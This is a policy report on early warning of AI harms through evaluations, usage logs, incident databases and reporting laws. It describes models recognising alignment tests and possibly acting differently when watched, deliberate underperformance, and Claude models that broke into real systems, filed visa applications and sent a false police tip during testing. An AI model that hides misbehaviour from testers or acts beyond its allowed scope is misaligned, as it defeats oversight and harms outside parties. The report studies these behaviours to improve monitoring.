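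A run of failures offers only limited reassurance. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten independent tests in a row. An attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, and many criminal groups could afford that many at a few hundred dollars each.

### How developers can influence the results

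Developers run most of the tests on their own models. They can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what score counts as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their promises. The scores cover written policies, so a low score does not prove that a company's practice is poor.

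How to measure AI ability became a public dispute in late 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens.

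Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and testers can avoid contamination by using newly written text. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the practice-and-reward method used in post-training. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

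Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but Kaplan's technical objection is strong. He also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Perplexity might work as one measure among several, but a binding limit would give developers a strong incentive to improve whatever the limit doesn't cover.

Outside review is the main defence against selective testing, provided that the reviewer has enough access and can publish unwelcome findings. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and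 less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR see those examples and did not use its right to veto or redact the review. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

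METR had wider access for its November review, which covered the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the relevant capability doubled every four months, it would have nearly doubled in the 113 days before METR published the review.

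### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort the results by behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought, so Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during the company's own behavioural tests to look for an effect on the model's choices. In 43 per cent of transcripts, its method linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the system card gives little or no estimate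 of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave there in 5 per cent of cases, which is 25 times the rate seen in testing. A result of 0.2 per cent could also come from a model that rarely misbehaves in any setting, so testers need to compare the model's behaviour in situations that differ mainly in how much they resemble a test.

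Tests of ability are less vulnerable because a model cannot fake breaking into a network. But it could fail on purpose, so a success is more informative than a failure.

### What evaluations can decide

Evaluations are best suited to a developer's decisions about release, safeguards and access. The delay inside the company can be a few days, and holding back a release takes effect immediately. OpenAI's highest risk category for hacking, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, preliminary tests could not rule out that level, so OpenAI tested its safeguards and security controls more thoroughly. It didn't need proof that the model was dangerous, because stronger safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

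The same kind of test can show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent matter because attackers can keep trying. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and it reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists.

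AISI published its results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, so governments can use these results in a release decision only if testers share them privately beforehand. Published results can still warn defenders. After the Zero Energy tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, models with public weights trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI later found narrower gaps. A bank that takes a year to replace its old systems may therefore still be replacing them when attackers can run a model comparable to today's leading ones without the developer's safeguards.

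Evaluations are a poor way to discover harms nobody has foreseen, because someone has to think of a danger before designing a test for it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Good results can also create false confidence, as they did before the GPT-4o update.

Even harm that occurs during a test can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one case, from January 2026, in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, while gathering material for METR. The record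 had existed for about seven months, but the testers were measuring whether the model could break into a simulated network, and nobody had checked whether the network was real.

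## Usage telemetry

Once a model is in use, its developer's servers record what people ask it and how it answers. These logs can reveal misuse and failures that testers did not anticipate. The developer's filters can raise an alarm within seconds, and its staff can find subtler problems within days, but the public has to wait weeks or months for whatever the company publishes. Outsiders can also count traces that no developer controls, such as downloads of the tools that AI agents use, but these counts reveal little about any particular harm.

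### From a log to an alarm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers check their logs in stages. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen each request and answer as it passes. Slower classifiers then use more computation to examine the flagged cases. Other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for failures the fast classifiers missed. Screening takes about a second and the slower checks perhaps minutes or hours, while periodic reviews can be no faster than the interval between them.

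Developers need the slower checks mainly because of false alarms. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A fast filter with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, reading them would fill more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts a day. A slower classifier with the same error rates would reduce these to about 1,810 conversations, of which 810 are harmful. Reading them would take 19 shifts, but the classifier would also discard 90 harmful conversations. If both classifiers tend to misread the same slang, staff will have more conversations to read.

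### Finding patterns with Clio

Classifiers find only what they were trained to find. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to look for patterns nobody had listed in advance. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic or the user's task, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters. A model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy. Before the analyst sees anything, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information.

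In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct category 94 per cent of the time. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, cheap enough to repeat every day. In one cluster of real conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

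Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's filters. They had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where the scores and the filters disagreed. The filters flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The results are from 2024 and depend on a model's judgment of what is concerning, but the comparison is an easy way to look for conversations that a filter should flag but misses.

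Clio is weak on rare events because it needs many similar conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum cluster size. With that minimum, a pattern must occur at least once in 20,000 conversations to appear in a sample of a million. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts, but one person planning an attack would still not form a cluster.

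### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic also uses Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of public reports on what people do with its Claude models. The first, in February 2025, drew on about a million conversations from a single week. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the company planned at the time to publish a follow-up every six months, but reports have since come out more often. Anthropic (2026) published one on 15 January using data from November, and PPC Land describes another, published on 24 March, that used data from 5 to 12 February.

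For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations every day, in enough detail to show hourly patterns. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m., at 2.3 times their average frequency. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of conversations about tax was eight times its average in May. Outsiders learned of the April peak only seven to eleven weeks later, even though the data were sampled daily. Anthropic's public dashboard for the index lists its last update as 26 June 2026.

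The daily data help establish what is normal. Personal conversations rise from about 35 per cent of the total on weekdays to nearly 50 per cent at weekends, when more people ask for emotional support. An alarm based on such requests could go off every Saturday unless it allowed for the day of the week. But the published results are mostly shares, which are a poor measure of exposure. If Claude's users doubled and the share of medical questions stayed the same, about twice as many people would ask them, but the index would show no change.

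Logs also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. To learn more about this, Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users, of whom 10 per cent thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year. The respondents were far from typical workers, as about 30 per cent had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. A labour ministry could use the index to choose which occupations to study, but would need employment statistics to find out whether jobs were disappearing.

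### From detection to publication

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic warned affected organisations while it was still investigating the 2025 espionage campaign, but it published its account only in mid-November, about two months after noticing the hackers. Organisations that received no private warning had to wait for the published account.

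OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. These reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). The operators had reason to exaggerate to their superior, so the ChatGPT logs are better evidence of who was involved than of how many people the propaganda persuaded.

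One of the operators' claims concerned a fake email address they had used in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's report came more than four months later. OpenAI could have detected the accounts at any point in between, and it shared what it knew with the authorities.

| Publication | What it covers | Time to publication |
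|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, January 2026 | Conversations in November 2025 | 46 to 75 days |
| Economic Index, March 2026 | Conversations on 5–12 February | 40 to 47 days |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Tax peak of 14 April | 48 to 77 days |
| Anthropic's espionage report | Campaign detected in mid-September 2025 | About 2 months from detection |
| OpenAI's October 2026 report | Russian operators' act in May | 130 to 160 days from the act |

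Some delay is justified, because early publication could warn attackers before investigators have found all their accounts. Threat reports also have no fixed schedule. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came out only 44 days before the October report. The lack of a report in a given month is therefore not evidence that no misuse occurred.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

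OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or dependence.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

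ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. According to the Australian Psychological Society, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlapped.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. It warned that the results might "change materially" as its methods improved. It also acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to be useful would flag some conversations wrongly, but the announcement gives no error rates. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 each week and OpenAI did not correct for this, those 400,000 people would make up a third of the suicide estimate and about 70 per cent of the psychosis estimate.

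The figures are still useful as a measure of exposure, because they show that even a small flaw in how ChatGPT responds to distress could affect many people. They do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, so adding them to a count of AI harms would be a mistake. They also cannot yet be tracked on a control chart, because OpenAI says that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

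OpenAI used the same guides to judge a model update and estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The two comparisons used different conversations and different earlier models, but both suggest a real improvement.

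### Traces outside the companies

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for AISI, uses public sources to study tools that connect AI agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools, which might let an agent read a calendar or send a payment. Stein found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers and used a language model to sort them by what they let an agent do. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that were of tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

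Public tools can appear well before wider use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The delay between collecting and publishing data can also be fairly short. Stein collected the download figures on 1 March 2026 and published the study that month.

The data are noisy, however. Stein could obtain download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. These figures count installations, not how often agents used a tool, and they exclude tools that companies build for themselves. A simple script can also inflate them. AI has made new tools much easier to write, which may explain part of the growth in payment servers. Stein found signs of AI help in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

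Other outside sources fill some of the gaps. OpenRouter's data covers several providers because it passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. According to research that Stein cites, requests involving tools reached about 15 per cent of the text OpenRouter processed by late 2025. Its data excludes customers who go directly to a developer. Surveys can reach those customers and ask about safeguards. In one survey that Stein cites, 68 per cent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. But surveys are slower and depend on honest answers.

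### What the logs miss

Even a developer that keeps every log will miss some failures. In a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. Software can detect an outage more easily than bad medical advice, so monitors probably find a smaller share of the harms that matter for early warning. The study's figure also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors detected.

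A model with public weights leaves no central log when people run it on their own computers. If a cloud company hosts the model, the company has records, but its customers often expect it not to read them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The model developer's own logs would not show such an attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy the models.

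### Selective publication and scattered abuse

Outsiders see only the telemetry that developers choose to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing it, even when doing so would serve the public interest. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a project that collects real conversations for public analysis. Threat reports have a similar weakness, because they make a developer look vigilant and the developer can leave out the cases it caught late.

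Abusers can distort the logs by dividing their work among accounts and companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. If five developers each investigate any group that makes 100 suspicious requests a day, a group can send 80 to each developer, or 400 a day in total, without being investigated. Clio can link accounts within one company, but finding this group would require developers to share information about their users with competitors.

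### Should regulators have access?

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask AI companies for data such as usage by sector and region, the purpose of users' requests, and how often models use tools. Companies could share this data voluntarily, as payment firms do with Britain's Office for National Statistics, or be legally required to. Voluntary arrangements are more flexible, but the companies with the best government relations may provide the most data, which would bias the results.

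The strongest objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and crimes, and a government that could search those conversations would have a powerful means of surveillance. Removing names only partly solves this, because the remaining details can identify someone. Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse, since competitors could use figures by sector or region to find customers. Details of how people evade safeguards could help others do the same.

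In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR use Anthropic Insights to study their own questions. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. They were free to publish inconvenient findings, and Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers what it had changed. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of categories and conversations in each study. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations.

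The pilot was slow and expensive, and the privacy rules made errors hard to find. Because the researchers could not read the conversations, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection with more casual and creative use. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Aggregated figures would be enough for many regulatory decisions. A health regulator deciding whether to examine chatbots' advice on medicines needs to know roughly how many people ask for it, but not who they are. Sending the figures to the regulator in confidence would also protect trade secrets, although Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality has allowed conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. Aggregation works badly for rare, severe cases, because minimum cluster sizes exclude them. The developer would need to report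 those cases to the regulator, which would need a court order to see the conversation itself.

### Decisions that telemetry can feed

Live logs are best suited to a developer's own fast decisions, such as blocking a request, suspending an account or rolling back an update. A noisy filter may justify refusing one answer, but closing a business customer's account needs a slower check and a human reader, which can add days. Developers can also warn victims and the authorities privately, and a regulator could begin to act on such a warning within days.

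Published summaries arrive too late for decisions like Malaysia's block on Grok, which took eight days. They can still help regulators decide which uses to investigate and legislators see which uses are growing. Threat reports can help security teams and social networks know what to look for next, but a report that appears four months after a fake document began to circulate is too late to protect an election held in those four months.

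Outside traces are most useful to officials who have no access to company data and are deciding where to look. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* describes monitoring of agent tools that the institute ran with the Bank of England. A financial regulator that saw payment tools multiply could ask banks how they limit transfers by agents, but it would need another source to learn whether any of those transfers had gone wrong.

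## Incident reports

Incident reports can show harm that usage logs miss, but usually only in time to prevent similar harm later. Volunteers and software compile some reports from the news into public databases, while other reports go to an authority because a law requires them. The databases cover almost every kind of harm but miss most events. Legally required reports can be nearly complete, but so far reporting laws cover few AI harms.

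### Two databases built from the news

The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Volunteers send the AIID news articles, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors group these into incidents. The AIM takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. By mid-2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

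These methods affect the counts. The AIID received 84 per cent of its submissions from 123 named contributors, so its count could fall if a few of them stopped submitting. The AIM's software processes news in a moving four-day window and may treat articles published further apart as separate events, so a death that leads to a lawsuit a year later can appear twice.

Entry dates can mislead too. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AIM entry, covers three of the cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. It is dated 1 September, but the events took place between April and July, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Anyone who counted by entry date would see a cluster of break-ins in September.

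Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record of it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If each filter let through seven harms in ten, about 12 per cent would reach the database. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in English passes the filters easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

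### Checking a database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where we can measure how much a press-based database misses. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to declare its total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID. It also measured how long it took for incidents involving self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to be reported.

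| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 75 | 296 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Mean reporting delay | 170 days | 17 days (after 2021) |
| Median reporting delay | About 17 days (implied by the fitted model) | 1 day (after 2021) |

The study highlights a mean reporting delay of 170 days for cars and a median of one day for deepfakes, but comparing the two exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports raise a mean and hardly affect a median. By the mean, deepfake reports arrive about ten times as fast as car reports. Part of that gap comes from leaving out the early deepfakes, some of which became known only years later.

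The comparison with California's records runs from January 2019 to February 2025, a span of 74 months, although the figure in the study is 85. The AIID had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

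Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. These run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that two sources achieve:

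kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the AIID was almost useless for identifying the phase that California's records showed.

Low agreement doesn't mean that the AIID's entries are wrong, because the database was never meant to count every minor collision, and its series includes incidents outside California and others involving Teslas with a human supervising. But an official who used it to follow the crash trend could have been badly misled. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month, and that number fell to almost none, while the AIID series rose because the accident attracted so much coverage.

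The AIID series is also too sparse to reveal a change quickly. It averages about 0.6 incidents a month with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a doubling would raise it by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A CUSUM chart that gives one false alarm in 200 readings takes seven readings to detect a rise of a full standard deviation. A doubling is a smaller rise, so with monthly data the chart would need more than seven months to detect it.

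Mileage helps to explain the trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat over the period while the rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the reports and judge the phase themselves, with statistics as one input. They identified Cruise's arrival on California's roads in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023 from AIID entries alone. That is encouraging, but they already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would give the entries to people who did not know that history.

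### An early turn in the deepfake series

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues instead tried to remove the effects of publicity and wider use from the AIID's monthly counts. After a nowcasting correction for late reports, they used the time trend, Google searches for "deepfake" and the availability of deepfake software to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. They measured availability by the number of stars for eight popular tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They then used an algorithm to divide the months into periods that differed in the average gap between actual and expected incidents.

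The adjusted signal moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, until the data ended. Raw counts remained near zero throughout 2022 and surged only in 2023. On this reading, the adjustment would have given almost a year's warning.

An analyst in April 2022 probably could not have detected the break in deepfake incidents, with only a single month of evidence. The algorithm found it using data up to September 2025. The date also depends on how many periods the algorithm divides the series into. With three periods, the last break falls in March 2022, but with five, the sharp rise begins in January 2023, about when the raw counts surged. Abraham and colleagues link the earlier date to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023. Under many different settings, the algorithm still found the broader pattern, that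 deepfake incidents moved from a low level to a persistently higher one.

The choice of exposure measure matters just as much. The signal was adjusted for the tools' stars, which show how many people liked a tool rather than how many used it for fraud. In the last eight months of the series, incidents reached a record 13.2 a month, but the adjusted signal fell back almost to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars.

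### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler method that compares two periods, typically consecutive years. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what time. The next step is to estimate total harm, *H*, and exposure, *E*, in each period. The change in harm per unit of exposure is then

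(*H*₂ / *H*₁) / (*E*₂ / *E*₁),

where a result above 1 means that each use has become more harmful. Together with the trend in exposure, this puts the harm in one of five classes.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Measures for those still exposed |
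| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current strategy |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain | At least one trend is too uncertain | Better data |

The main example is Americans seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a harmful event if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID for matching entries. It found two for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all the increase came from two composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a single event. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote harm. Of the other ten,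 six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and one was a composite based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

The AIM produced eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Anyone relying on the raw matches would report a nearly tenfold rise based on four cases.

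The databases therefore gave only a lower bound, and the analysts based their main estimate on other sources. They took OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent of weekly users showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to all the main chatbots in every month. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the answers were unsatisfactory.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
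| Conversations seeking support (*E*) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with unsatisfactory answers (*H*) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per unit of exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating" because the share of bad answers fell while use grew. But the number of bad answers still rose by about 1.6 million, so the label could falsely reassure anyone who did not see the figures.

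The estimate also depends heavily on one company, OpenAI. Because the 0.15 per cent never changes, exposure follows the number of users, and the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's scores for its own models on deliberately difficult conversations. If other chatbots improved less, the true share for 2025 would be higher than 33 per cent, but the class would change to "escalating" only if the share exceeded 60 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, and gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent.

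Crime is harder to classify because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams could be classified. The method is also slow because it compares whole years. It cannot classify 2025 until the year is over, and it cannot show a spike that rises and falls within the year.

### Echoes between sources

The composite entries are part of a wider problem, where one piece of evidence can appear to be several. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post from early 2026 which stated that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The study was the blog post, which summarised incidents that contributors had found mostly in the news.

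Research can also feed back into the databases. The AIM's filters let through articles that explain a pattern or describe a possible weakness, so it can record press coverage of a study of incidents as a new incident. Its self-harm matches included general reports on how chatbots tend to respond to the subject. An official who found the same claim in a newspaper, a database and a study might mistake it for three independent confirmations.

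Repeated reports of the same evidence also make capture-recapture estimates unreliable, because the AIID and the AIM probably draw on many of the same articles and duplicate entries distort the counts. Analysts can reduce the error by tracing each entry to its original evidence and counting composite entries separately.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws could supply more complete data. The table shows how the main American and European rules stood in early December 2026.

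| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the voluntary code of practice | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
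| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House task force | Not specified | "Immediately" | Demanded in October 2026; no stated penalty |

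The 5-day limit in the EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools and medical devices, will have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

The legal definitions of a reportable incident are narrow. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's "serious incident" depends mainly on harm that has already occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or injury. California's definition does include one warning sign, which is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline will speed up reports without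 widening what developers must report.

Most of these reports will also stay out of public view. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that neither American state requires developers to disclose incidents to the public. Researchers therefore cannot yet compare these reports with the press databases, the way Abraham and colleagues compared California's collision records.

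### The visa forms

A legal deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers an incident, which can be months after the event. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website during testing. The model had submitted one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

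Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. The State Department learned of the May application 130 to 160 days after the model sent it, and of the August applications after 38 to 68 days. Reporting on the day of discovery would have shortened these delays by less than three weeks. Finding the May application within a month or two would have been far more useful, because Anthropic could then have changed the test before the model sent 19 more applications.

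The same disclosure covered a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a public site for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. Haiku 4.5 is a small model released in 2025, so neither a compute threshold nor a test for dangerous capabilities would have singled it out.

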